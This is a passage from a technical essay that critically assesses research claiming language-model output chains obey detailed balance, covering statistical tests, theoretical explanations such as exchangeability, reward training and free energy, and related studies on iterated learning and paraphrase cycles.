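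The ceiling is more useful for finding circulation. With plenty of data, a reversible chain would have a correlation close to 1, so 0.96 would be too low for a reversible chain. With sparse data, the ceiling falls, and a shortfall caused by circulation becomes hard to distinguish from noise.

The most direct remedy is to test V on pairs that were not used to fit it. Song and colleagues tested V on the same pairs they fitted it to, but they have released their code and data, so other researchers could run a held-out test. In the six-answer chain, such a test would reveal the problem for pairs within a group. When the pair A and B is left out, the other transitions put A and B 0.55 nats apart, while the measured log ratio is 1.10 nats in the opposite direction.

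### Triangles

The triangles provide evidence that doesn't depend on a fitted V. Song and colleagues found 140 triangles in the word game and 620 among the formulas. They report that the logarithms of the transition probabilities add up to roughly the same total in both directions around each triangle, within the errors.

This is the right test, and the best reply to the objection that a fitting procedure will always find something. In the six-answer chain, the correlation looks excellent, but the triangles would reveal the circulation if the model took each step often enough.

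A plot of one total against the other can make the evidence for a potential look stronger than it is, because both totals contain the same three values of N₀. Suppose every step in two triangles occurred twice, but the model was given each formula 10 times in the first triangle and 100 times in the second. Both totals are then 6.9 nats lower for the second triangle. Differences in sampling therefore spread the points along the diagonal, whether or not a potential exists. The evidence for or against a potential is each point's distance from the diagonal, compared with the error in that distance.

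Those errors can be large. For the formulas, Song and colleagues included triangles in which each transition occurred at least twice. With exactly two observations of each step, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about 1.7 nats, so a triangle in which one direction is five times as likely as the other would not stand out.

Testing all the triangles together is more sensitive. Suppose there are 100 independent triangles, each step occurred twice, and the true loop sums are typically about 1 nat. The average squared difference would then be about a third larger than expected from noise alone, an excess of 2.4 standard deviations. The test would probably detect a general tendency to circulate at this level, provided the error estimates are accurate. They may not be, because the usual formula for the error of a logarithm is unreliable for counts of two.

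It is also unclear how many independent tests the triangles provide. There could be far fewer than 620 if the same few formulas appear in most of the triangles. Seventeen formulas with transitions in both directions between every pair would form 680 triangles, of which only 120 are independent. Similarly, 11 words could form 165 triangles, of which only 45 are independent, so the 140 triangles in the word game might amount to a few dozen independent tests.

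Requiring two observations of every step also removes the triangles most likely to break the rule. The strongly circulating loop was excluded from 94% of datasets when each step had to occur at least once. With this stricter filter, it would remain in fewer than one dataset in 1,000.

Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the triangles in advance and prompting the model with each triangle's states enough times to make the errors small. If every step has a probability of about 10%, detecting a loop sum of 0.5 takes roughly 1,900 prompts per state, or 5,700 per triangle. Twenty separate triangles would take 114,000 prompts, a little over twice the number of transitions in the formula dataset.

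### What happens with better-sampled states?

If noise is the main reason the data depart from a potential, reducing the noise should improve the fit. Song and colleagues tested the effect of sampling by raising the minimum number of times a state had to be sampled to be included. The correlation fell to 0.82, and chi-squared per degree of freedom, which should be about 1 if noise is the only source of misfit, rose from 0.85 to 1.2.

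The correlation may be lower because the states that the program sampled often have more similar potentials than the full set. A narrower range of values lowers a correlation even if the typical error stays the same. The spread of the differences in V would have to shrink by about 40% to lower the correlation from 0.92 to 0.82, and by more if better sampling also reduced the errors. If this explanation is right, a chi-squared value of 1.2 is still close enough to 1 to support approximate detailed balance.

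The rival explanation is that noise had masked real departures. More data shrink the error bars but don't change a real circulation, so it becomes larger relative to the errors and chi-squared rises. A narrower range of V alone would not cause this rise.

The significance of a chi-squared value of 1.2 per degree of freedom depends on the number of degrees of freedom. With 100, it is only 1.4 standard deviations above 1, so a reversible chain would reach it fairly often. With 1,000, it is 4.5 standard deviations above 1 and very unlikely to be chance. The value also depends on whether chi-squared is divided by the number of pairs or the number of independent loops. If fitting V had used up half of the pairs, a value of 0.85 per pair would be 1.7 per independent loop.

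Even if the excess is real, it may be small. With about ten observations in each direction, a value of 1.2 corresponds to a typical misfit of at most 0.2 nats, so the potential would get the ratio between a step and its reverse wrong by around 20%. An error of that size would rule out exact detailed balance, but V would still be a good approximation for the well-sampled states. A series of larger samples from the same states would settle whether the excess is real. If chi-squared kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of prompts, the departure from detailed balance would be real and its size could be measured.

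### Changing the loss function

The logistic loss gave basically the same results in both large experiments, so the results don't appear to come from an unusual choice of action.

This agreement shows that the overall ordering of the states is stable. It doesn't test detailed balance, because the two losses also agreed on a chain that has no exact potential, the three-state chain with one probability doubled.

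The size of the action is not a test either. Song and colleagues found that the fitted values of V have a roughly bell-shaped distribution in both experiments, with a standard deviation σ of 4.4 for the formulas and 2.3 for the words. Assuming detailed balance and ignoring finer structure in the transitions, they derived an approximation for the minimum action, 1/(σ√π), on a scale where a flat potential gives 1. This approximation gives 0.13 for the formulas and 0.25 for the words, compared with actual values of 0.15 and 0.20.

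The formula predicts the order correctly and the size roughly. But σ and the minimum action both come from the same fit, and there are only two cases. A small action shows that common transitions tend to go downhill, but it does not establish detailed balance, because a chain that only ever went downhill would also have an action of almost zero and could not satisfy detailed balance.

### From a physical law to a tendency

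Song and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 10 December 2025. In its abstract, they claimed the "first discovery of a macroscopic physical law" in how language models generate text. In the abstract of the second version, dated 28 October 2026, they instead report "evidence consistent with a tendency toward detailed balance" and offer an effective description of the models' behaviour. The new wording suits the data better. The revised version has a digital identifier from the American Physical Society, which publishes the Physical Review journals.

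The abstract still includes the inference that models may learn potentials instead of rules, but none of the tests compares the two. Finding circulation would not rule out a learned potential either, because the circulation could come from how the prompt presents the options.

The two versions also show how repeatable the measurements are. The first version calls its Claude model Claude-4 and estimates the number of prompts per word by dividing 20,000 by five. The revised version names Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses the actual number. Both versions report results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the potentials relative to ATTITUDE.

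| Model and word | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, PERSONAL | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude, PROBLEM | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemini, DISCIPLINE | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini, EXCELLENT | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini, BLISSFUL | 5.2 | 4.9 |

ATTITUDE is lowest for both models in both versions, DISCIPLINE is only slightly higher for Gemini, and the other words are 4 to 5 nats higher. The order of the other words is less stable, since EXCELLENT and BLISSFUL change places.

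For Claude, some of the change is too large to be sampling noise. The move from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL occurred 66 times in the first dataset and 31 times in the second, and the resulting change in potential is about three times its standard error. The share of moves from BUZZY to TURKEY also rose, from about 6% to 36%. The two datasets evidently describe different chains, so a potential for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Both graphs are stars, so the comparison still cannot test detailed balance.

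### Has anyone else tested it?

No one appears to have independently replicated the results yet, or tested models newer than the three in the word game, which all date from 2025.

The closest independent work, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), studies the same kind of process but doesn't test for a potential. At each step, a model received only a fixed prompt and its own previous output, which it either rephrased or translated into another language and back. Some runs settled into a small set of recurring sentences, and others were still producing new ones when the experiment ended.

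Both outcomes make detailed balance hard to test, as in the word game. A chain that settles on a few sentences may have no loops, like Claude's star of words. A chain that keeps producing new sentences rarely returns to an old one, so it yields few two-way pairs. Geng and colleagues found that the diversity of the sentences can rise or fall depending on the first sentence and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A replication could vary the temperature to look for a range with many states and frequent returns. But changing the temperature changes the transition probabilities, so each setting would need its own potential and test.

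The standard of proof also depends on what the researchers claim. Vastola and Rajan chose detailed balance as a null hypothesis because it describes the least sequence-like behaviour a Markov model can have. Song and colleagues propose detailed balance as a finding about language models, so they need measurements precise enough to rule out departures that would matter. The triangles and the formula search make strong, general circulation unlikely in the states they sampled well, but they don't rule out loops in which one direction is two or three times as likely as the other.

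## Why might a language model's transitions fit a potential at all?

Physics guarantees detailed balance for molecules at equilibrium, but not for language models. If a model's answers satisfy it, the reason must lie in how each answer depends on the example in the prompt. Several derivations show how this could happen, each assuming that some relation between two answers is the same in both directions.

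### Exchangeable answers

In the word game, the prompt shows one word and asks for another. Suppose the model answers as if both words came from the same source and their order did not matter. Then the probability p(f, g) of getting f then g equals p(g, f), the probability of getting g then f. Statisticians call such draws exchangeable.

The model sees f and draws its answer from the conditional probability

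T(g←f) = p(g | f) = p(f, g) / p(f).

Multiplying by p(f) gives

p(f) T(g←f) = p(f, g) = p(g, f) = p(g) T(f←g),

which is detailed balance with p in place of π. The potential is V(f) = −ln p(f), so a word has a low potential if the model would have expected it as an example before seeing any.

For instance, suppose that words come from two equally likely kinds of list. Everyday lists contain A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and specialist lists contain them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Seeing A raises the probability of an everyday list to 0.75, so the chance that B comes next is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.275. The same calculation gives 0.44 for A after B. Dividing the first chance by the second gives 0.625, which equals p(B)/p(A) = 0.25/0.40.

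The word game also forbids repetition. If the model redraws whenever it gets f again, detailed balance still holds, but V(f) increases by −ln[1 − p(f | f)]. Detailed balance also holds when researchers leave repetitions out of the counts.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(f) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| V, repetitions allowed | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| V, repetitions banned | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.80 |

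C is more familiar than B, but it has the higher potential once repetitions are banned. C mostly comes from specialist lists, which consist largely of C, so the ban affects C more than B.

Exchangeability has a testable consequence beyond detailed balance. Researchers could ask the model for a word without showing an example, estimate p(f) from many answers, and check whether −ln p(f) matches the fitted potential after correcting for repetitions. Song and colleagues do not report such a test.

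Other experiments suggest that exchangeability holds only roughly. If it held exactly, a model's predictions would not drift on average as the model added its own samples to the prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested this and found that the models passed for short sequences of samples but drifted over longer ones. A prompt in the word game contains only one example, which is the more favourable case, but passing this test does not guarantee exchangeability.

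Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, had models fill in a set of related answers and then redraw them one at a time, each given all the others. If the order of the answers made no difference to the model, redrawing would leave their distribution unchanged. Choi and colleagues say this condition does not hold in general. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged 64 claimed solutions to school maths problems together. It judged 79% correctly in a single pass in random order and 89% with redrawing, which suggests that order did matter.

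### Chains of guesses

Psychologists have used a similar argument since the 2000s to study what people expect. In iterated learning, one person sees some data and guesses what produced them, a program generates new data from that guess, and the next person guesses from the new data. Suppose everyone is Bayesian, meaning that they combine the data with a prior (what they believed beforehand) and draw their guess from the resulting probabilities. The guesses then converge to the prior.

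This chain is also reversible. Write h for a guess and d for the data. The long-run flow from guess h to guess h′ is

p(h) T(h′←h) = Σ_d p(d) p(h | d) p(h′ | d),

and swapping h and h′ leaves the right side unchanged. The list example has the same structure, with the kind of list as the hidden cause. So does the round-trip translation that Geng and colleagues studied, provided that the model's translations in both directions come from one joint distribution over pairs of sentences.

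Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, the prompt gave a man's age and GPT-4 predicted how long he would live. The program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and put it in the next prompt. Each task used 100 chains of 12 steps.

The results resembled those from people in tasks about cause and effect, coin flips and everyday quantities such as the running times of films. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the recovered priors could predict GPT-4's separate judgements about causes. For causes that produce an effect, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with these judgements, against 0.85 for a prior that treats every strength of cause as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and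 0.72, although the recovered prior had a slightly larger typical error. This modestly supports the claim that the chains recovered GPT-4's priors.

In the coin-flip experiment, the program gave GPT-4 the outcome of ten flips, had it predict the number of heads in another 100, and used that prediction to simulate the next ten. Oddly, most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4's predictions were based on the assumption that coins are completely biased.

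Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such expectation could produce this result. Suppose the model repeats the observed proportion, predicting 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10. The average number of heads stays the same from round to round, but chance moves each chain up or down, and a chain that reaches 0 or 10 heads stays there. Of chains that start with 3 heads, 30% end at all heads and 70% at none. The final distribution therefore depends on the starting point and the procedure, and Cui and Yu call it a "false prior". Such a chain also has no finite potential, because it can enter those two states but cannot leave them.

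Cui and Yu tested six models by varying the starting point, since sampling from a fixed prior should lead to the same distribution from any start. GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the proportion-repeating model, even at a temperature of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from every start. GPT-4o nearly always ended at 100% heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so 100% was the only value where it could get stuck. In the lifespan task, all the models reached similar distributions from every start. The objection therefore applies to some models on some tasks. Cui and Yu did not retest GPT-4.

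A chain can become independent of its starting point without having converged to a prior. The circulating three-state chain does this, although no exchangeable distribution could produce it. Loop sums would be a stricter check on the guesses.

Near-deterministic answers are also a problem for the exchangeable account of the word game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered ATTITUDE all 3,500 times that it saw PERSONAL. If these answers were draws from the model's beliefs about which words appear together, those beliefs would have to include that PERSONAL almost never appears with any word except ATTITUDE. It is more plausible that the model has a favourite answer.

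These studies keep the model's weights fixed. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies prior biases if learning from the prompt is approximately Bayesian. The paper reports less regular changes when each generation of a model is fine-tuned on the previous generation's output, so the argument for fixed models may not apply to retraining.

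### Similarity and attractiveness

A favourite answer fits more naturally into an account that does not require the model to be Bayesian. Suppose that the probability of an answer depends on how similar it is to the example and how attractive it is in its own right:

T(g←f) = s(f, g) w(g) / Z(f).

Here s(f, g) is similarity, w(g) is attractiveness, and Z(f) is the sum of s(f, g) w(g) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If similarity is symmetric, it cancels in the ratio of a step to its reverse:

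T(g←f) / T(f←g) = w(g) Z(g) / [w(f) Z(f)].

The chain is therefore reversible, with V(f) = −ln w(f) − ln Z(f).

An answer can have a low potential because it is attractive or because it is similar to many attractive answers, which makes Z large. The account also predicts that if the prompt forbids some answers, the relative probabilities of the remaining answers should stay the same, while the potentials of words similar to the forbidden ones should rise.

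In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) used a program that generated images, such as faces, and could adjust ten features of each with sliders. At each step, the program moved one slider to a random position and asked a model to choose between the old and new images, for example by picking the more trustworthy face. Suppose the model picks the new image g over the old image f with probability w(g)/[w(f) + w(g)], the Bradley–Terry rule, where w is a positive weight for each image. The program proposes each change and its reverse equally often, and the denominator is the same in both directions, so the step satisfies detailed balance with the potential V = −ln w.

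Here the program supplies much of the symmetry, and the model only chooses between two images. But the balance holds only for individual steps. A full round of ten steps is not reversible in general, because the program adjusts the sliders in a fixed order and a reversed recording would show them moving in the opposite order. The word game has no program to propose changes symmetrically, so any symmetry in similarity has to come from the model.

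This form can fit any reversible chain, so fitting it to the transitions explains nothing by itself. If we set w(g) = π(g) and s(f, g) = T(g←f)/π(g), detailed balance guarantees that s is symmetric. Exchangeability can also describe any reversible chain, because π(f)T(g←f) is then a symmetric joint distribution. Either account explains the transitions only if researchers measure its components separately, for example by asking the model in other prompts how similar two words are.

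### Training with rewards

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text first, and then train it further to produce answers that score well. The second stage typically maximises a reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If r(f, g) is the reward for answering g to a prompt containing f, the best possible model under this scheme is

T(g←f) = T₀(g←f) exp[r(f, g)/β] / Z(f),

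where T₀ is the original model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(f) again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the original model is reversible with potential V₀ and the reward depends only on the answer, r(g), then the trained model is reversible too. Its potential is

V(f) = V₀(f) − r(f)/β − ln Z(f).

We can try this on the reversible chain with states A, B and C, using a reward that multiplies the weight of C by 4, so that r(C)/β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

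| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| V before training | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Z | 1.24 | 1.30 | 2.95 |
| V after training | 0.48 | 0.94 | −0.86 |

C's potential falls from 0.92 nats above A's to 1.34 nats below it, a drop of 2.25 nats. The reward contributes 1.39 nats directly, and the normalising terms contribute the rest. Training makes the model more likely both to move to C and to stay there.

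Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, used this argument to explain the first version of Song and colleagues' results. Their theorem has two assumptions. One is that the reward measures improvement on a single scale, r(f, g) = h(g) − h(f), where h is the quality of an answer. The other is that the original model satisfies

ln[T₀(g←f) / T₀(f←g)] = ln p(g) − ln p(f),

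where p is the probability of each answer in the training data. They conclude that the trained model satisfies detailed balance with V = −h/β − ln p − ln Z.

Reversing a step changes the reward h(g) − h(f) by 2[h(g) − h(f)], but the proof omits the factor of 2. The conclusion still holds because the term −h(f) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the model's output probabilities. The published formula is correct if we take the reward to be h(g) and compute Z from it.

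The assumption about the original model matters more because it is itself detailed balance. Tan and Hong apply the theorem to the word game by setting h to zero, which removes the reward. The trained model is then the same as the original, so the theorem's conclusion is the same as its assumption. They justify that assumption by arguing that pairs of answers in the training data may be roughly symmetric at the level of meaning or topic, which is again exchangeability. Reward training can preserve existing detailed balance, but this argument doesn't show how it would create it.

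If training for following instructions rewards every valid word equally and nearly eliminates failures, the formula predicts that the probability of each valid answer to f will be divided by the share of answers to f that were valid before training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this would have the same effect as leaving failures out of the counts, which reduces the gap between PERSONAL and ATTITUDE from 4.74 to 0.69 nats, even though the reward favours neither word.

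A reward that depends on both answers can also break detailed balance. Suppose graders prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. If each step to a preferred answer earns ½β ln 3 and each reverse step loses the same amount, training turns a symmetric three-state chain into one that is three times as likely to step forwards as backwards. Tan and Hong's assumption about the reward rules out such loops. They also assume that training reaches the optimum, while Song and colleagues say that the role of training in shaping V is still open.

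Tan and Hong derive several consequences of detailed balance, including that the distribution of answers never moves further from the stationary distribution, as measured by KL divergence. Observing this would not help confirm detailed balance because, as Geng and colleagues point out, it is true of any Markov chain with a stationary distribution.

### Free energy

Song and colleagues offer an account based on the many ways a model can arrive at the same answer. They borrow from energy-based models and assume that each complete token sequence has an energy E, which depends on the prompt. Standard language models define no explicit energy, they note, so it has to be reconstructed afterwards. They then add up the weights e^(−E) of all sequences that end in answer g when the prompt contains f. Minus the logarithm of this sum is the conditional free energy, F(g | f). The transition probability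 is then

T(g←f) = e^(−F(g | f)) / Z(f),

where Z(f) is the sum of the weights of all sequences.

An answer has low free energy if a few very likely chains of reasoning lead to it, or a great many unlikely ones. Suppose 1,000 chains lead to the same word, each with a probability of 0.0001. If a chain's energy is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, each chain has an energy of 9.21. Having 1,000 of them lowers the word's free energy by ln 1,000 = 6.91, to 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1.

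F(g | f) is the sum of a part that stays the same when f and g are swapped and a part that changes sign. The symmetric part can take any value, and Song and colleagues interpret it as the difficulty of getting from one answer to the other. Detailed balance holds if and only if the part that changes sign equals ½[h(f) − h(g)] for some function h that assigns one number to each answer, though h need not measure quality. In that case V = −h − ln Z, with V again in nats.

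This is the similarity account in the language of physics. The symmetric part of the free energy gives similarity, s = e^(−symmetric part), and h gives attractiveness, w = e^(h/2). The derivation shows what a potential would consist of, but not why h should exist. Song and colleagues acknowledge that because a model treats its input and output differently, the part of the free energy that changes sign need not reduce to a difference between two numbers. They describe whether it does so as "an empirical question".

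### Does a potential mean that the model has not learned rules?

Song and colleagues infer that models may learn potentials instead of rules. They argue that a potential would let a model judge how far any state is from its goal, and so avoid going in circles. But even a simple rule can satisfy detailed balance exactly.

A program for a different word game changes one letter of a five-letter word at random, and tries again from the same word until the result is in the dictionary. If a word f has n(f) neighbours, meaning dictionary words that differ from it by one letter, the program moves to each with probability 1/n(f). The probability of a step from f to g divided by that of the reverse step is n(g)/n(f), so the potential V = −ln n(f) fits the chain exactly. A word with 20 neighbours is 3.0 nats below a word with one. The program stores no potential and has no goal, but its rule works the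 same way in both directions.

Conversely, a program can score every answer on a single scale and still have transitions with no potential. Suppose it gives each of three answers a quality score and keeps them in the order A, B, C, returning to A after C. From the current answer, it moves to the next one with a probability that depends on that answer's score, and otherwise moves to the one after that. If all three have the same score and the probability of moving to the next answer is 0.75, the program is three times as likely to move forwards as backwards, so it circulates, and no potential can describe that.

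Cherep and colleagues point out that different decision processes can produce identical outputs. In Cui and Yu's coin flips, for example, sampling from an extreme prior and repeating the observed proportion lead to similar results.

Song and colleagues' random agents also leave this question open. The program generated a string of random integers from a starting number, or seed, the model predicted the next integer, and the program used that prediction as the seed for a new string. The transitions fitted a potential poorly. With GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.86 for a simulated reversible chain with the same amount of data. Song and colleagues conclude that detailed balance need not hold when the states have no meaning to the model.

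The result fits the symmetry accounts just as well. The strings generated from two seeds have no meaningful relation to each other, so there is no reason for the model to connect them equally in both directions. The result shows that detailed balance is not automatic, but a model that follows symmetric rules would also violate it on random strings.

To test the inference, researchers would have to examine a model's internal activity. They could search it for a quantity that tracks V, change that quantity, and check whether the transitions change as the potential predicts.

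### Prompts that break the symmetry

The example and the answer have different roles in a prompt like "improve this", unlike in "give another", so exchangeability gives no reason to expect detailed balance there. The other accounts still allow it in some cases. If the model rates quality on one scale and sometimes makes an answer worse, the instruction can simply make the potential steeper. Tan and Hong apply their theorem to self-correction in this way.

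A finite potential cannot describe a model that only ever moves to better answers, because the model never reverses its steps. It also cannot describe a model that goes in circles, which may happen when what counts as an improvement depends on the current draft. For example, the model might make a dull draft livelier, a lively draft more precise, and a precise draft plainer until it is dull again.

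Answers to some requests for "another" can circulate too. If a model asked for another day of the week usually names the following day, its answers cycle through the week in order. Days, months and seasons would make good tests, because all the accounts that lead to a potential predict no net flow around the cycle, while a habit of reciting lists in order would produce a strong flow.

The published results suggest that a symmetric request evidently does not guarantee symmetric answers. Asking Qwen2.5-72B for another five-letter word beginning with S looks symmetric, yet the correlation was 0.58, against 0.88 for a simulated reversible chain. The correlation was higher in the search for formulas, at 0.92 against 0.97 for the simulation, even though that prompt included earlier solutions and feedback on how well they fitted the data. The wider range of potentials among the formulas may explain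 part of this difference.

The formula search also used ten language models. Pooling their transitions preserves detailed balance if every model has the same potential, but usually breaks it if their potentials differ. The good fit is therefore some evidence that the models had similar potentials, unless a few of them produced most of the well-sampled transitions.

Another test of detailed balance takes less computation and needs no potential. It starts from any answer and repeatedly moves to the model's most likely next answer. If detailed balance holds, the long-run flow from f to g equals the flow from g to f. When the most likely step from f leads to g, the most likely step out of g therefore carries at least as much flow, since going back to f is one of the options. The flow can never fall along the path, so apart from exact ties, the path must end at one answer or alternate between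 two. Without such ties, a cycle of three or more answers would rule out detailed balance.

Geng and colleagues give two examples of repeated rephrasing with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", and Llama-3.1-8B also alternated between two sentences. Both results are consistent with detailed balance. However, greedy decoding does not always produce the most likely sentence, so a proper test would sample many rephrasings at each step and follow the most common one.

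## Does the description hold over long runs and in groups of models?

Researchers fit a potential to single steps, but it also makes predictions about longer runs. If detailed balance holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps k:

π(f) T_k(g←f) = π(g) T_k(f←g),

where T_k(g←f) is the chance of being at g exactly k steps after f. With two steps, every route from f through some state h to g carries as much long-run flow as the same route backwards, so the totals over all h are equal too. The same V should therefore fit the ratios for two steps, ten steps or a hundred. In the reversible chain with states A, B and C, the chance of going from A to B is 0.12 in one step and 0.192 in two. The chances of going from B to A are 0.20 and 0.320, so the ratio is 0.6 both times.

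These predictions assume that each answer depends only on the one before. Predictions about how often each state appears also need a run long enough for those frequencies to settle. Either condition can fail in practice.

### A hundred short chains

Song and colleagues tested longer runs of the word game with 100 ten-step chains, each starting from a different word. The starting points included common words, rare words such as KWANZAS, and nonsense strings such as ZZXX whose letters also add up to 100.

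| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that reached ATTITUDE | 89 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Average steps to the first ATTITUDE | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Outputs that were valid | 15.7% | 75.3% |
| ATTITUDE, share of valid outputs | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Second most common word, share of valid outputs | TURKEY, 16.6% | DISCIPLINE, 45.9% |

The researchers conclude that the models tend toward ATTITUDE whatever the starting words. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't test detailed balance, because a chain that circulates, and so violates detailed balance, can also lose all trace of its starting point.

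Gemini's results do allow a rough check on whether single steps predict ten. Its fitted potential puts DISCIPLINE 0.6 nats above ATTITUDE, so a settled chain should be at ATTITUDE about 65% of the time. The shares of valid outputs can't show this directly, because a chain that alternates between two words produces them almost equally often. But nearly every chain went to ATTITUDE first, so ATTITUDE leads by one in each chain that ended there and by none in each chain that ended at DISCIPLINE. The percentages correspond to 407 and 346 outputs, which means that about 61 of the 100 chains ended at ATTITUDE. That is within sampling error of 65, assuming that a failed attempt leaves the word unchanged. (Two words always have a potential, so this agreement is evidence only that the step probabilities carry over to longer runs.)

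TURKEY was Claude's second most common word and made up a sixth of the valid outputs, which seems to contradict its fitted potential. The model reached TURKEY only from BUZZY, a word it never revisits, so TURKEY's fitted potential is infinite and its long-run share should be zero.

The 1,000 attempts produced only 157 valid words, of which 108 were ATTITUDE and 26 were TURKEY. TURKEY's share was this large because a chain can pass through it once on the way to ATTITUDE, and the runs were too short for that one visit to become negligible. After reaching ATTITUDE, the model failed on about 98% of its attempts, so most chains added few further valid words. At the rates in the earlier table of Claude's transitions, the 89 chains that reached ATTITUDE would together add about three valid words per extra step, none of them TURKEY. TURKEY's share would fall to about 6% in runs of 100 steps and below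 1% in runs of 1,000.

We can therefore learn little from a potential about the states a chain visits on its way to lower potential. An agent stopped after a few steps could easily return an answer with infinite potential, and predicting how often this happens requires the transition probabilities.

### Why paraphrases alternate

In the word game, the model can move between answers that have little in common. Paraphrasing restricts it to texts with the same meaning, but there are still very many of these, so one might expect a model that repeatedly paraphrases its own output to keep moving to new wordings.

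In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds, each time giving the model only its latest version. The wording mostly went back and forth, with each new version tending to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini, for example, switched between calling the filibuster "a safeguard" and "a protection".

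Wang and colleagues' periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance (0 for identical texts, 1 for completely different ones) between texts two rounds apart. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, Mistral 7B 0.71, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, but they compared every pair of rounds and found that the odd-numbered versions formed one cluster and the even-numbered ones another.

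Alternation between two states is compatible with detailed balance because the number of steps from A to B in a sequence like ABABAB differs from the number from B to A by at most one. If the model always switches, both transition probabilities are 1 and the two states have the same potential. The sequence ABCABC has no reverse steps, so no finite potential can fit it.

This result is more informative because Wang and colleagues generated ten candidate paraphrases at each round and kept the most probable, which roughly follows the model's most likely path. Under detailed balance, such a path has to stop at one answer or alternate between two, apart from ties. A regular cycle of three would have counted against detailed balance, but they found cycles of two across models from several companies.

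The evidence is still indirect. The best of ten candidates may not be the most likely paraphrase, and the score measures resemblance instead of exact repetition. Suppose a model goes from A₁ to B₁ to A₂ to B₂ and back to A₁, where A₁ and A₂ differ by one word, as do B₁ and B₂. It would get a high periodicity score even though it is cycling through four texts in a fixed direction. Grouping sentences by similarity hides this cycle, which would show up in a count of exact sentences.

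Wang and colleagues attribute the alternation to paraphrasing being reversible. If one sentence is a natural rewording of another, the second is usually a natural rewording of the first. This explanation is close to the account in which symmetric similarity produces a potential. They found the same pattern in other reversible tasks, using paragraphs.

| Task | Periodicity score |
|---|---|
| Translating back and forth | 0.87 |
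| Polishing | 0.86 |
| Clarifying | 0.83 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 |
| Changing between informal and formal style | 0.65 |

The high score for polishing suggests that the model often undoes its own edits, which it would never do if it only moved to versions it rated as better.

The alternation also persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when they switched between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A prompt requiring more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered it only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Higher temperatures made successive versions differ more, but the alternation remained until the text became nonsense. The models evidently tend toward similar wordings, but this doesn't establish that they share a potential.

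### Forward and reverse perplexity

The paraphrasing study also comes close to measuring transitions in both directions. Wang and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each paraphrase given the text before it, and the reverse perplexity of each text given the paraphrase that followed. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens, and equals 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

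At first the reverse value was much higher than the forward value, so the model was unlikely to turn its own paraphrase back into the human original. Over the next few rounds the reverse value fell until the two were nearly equal. If a potential exists, the original text had a high potential, and the chain then moved to texts whose potentials were lower and roughly equal to one another.

"Roughly" can cover large differences in probability here, because perplexity is an average per token, while the potential depends on the probability of the whole text. GPT-4o-mini settled at a perplexity of about 1.19 on paragraphs. For a paragraph of 100 tokens, the difference between 1.19 and 1.25 is 4.9 nats, or a factor of about 137 in probability. Selecting the best of ten candidates also changes the transition probabilities, so the model's perplexity doesn't describe the actual chain exactly. A proper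 test would add up the log probabilities of whole texts around loops of three or more.

### Sentences that keep changing

Chains kept producing new sentences when researchers took one random output at each step instead of choosing the likeliest of ten. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps from each of 450 starting sentences, taken from books, film scripts and news reports. The chains had produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences after 50 steps, depending on the source, and 104 to 163 after 500.

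Most chains had not settled even then. During the last 50 steps, between 66% and 76% of them produced at least one new sentence, and only 5% to 11% were confined to three sentences or fewer. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly within 50 steps, but individual sentences inside them did.

This is consistent with the alternating paraphrases, because a chain that usually follows its most likely path but sometimes takes another can spend much of its time on a few sentences and still keep producing new ones. The new sentences do make it hard to measure each sentence's long-run share of the outputs.

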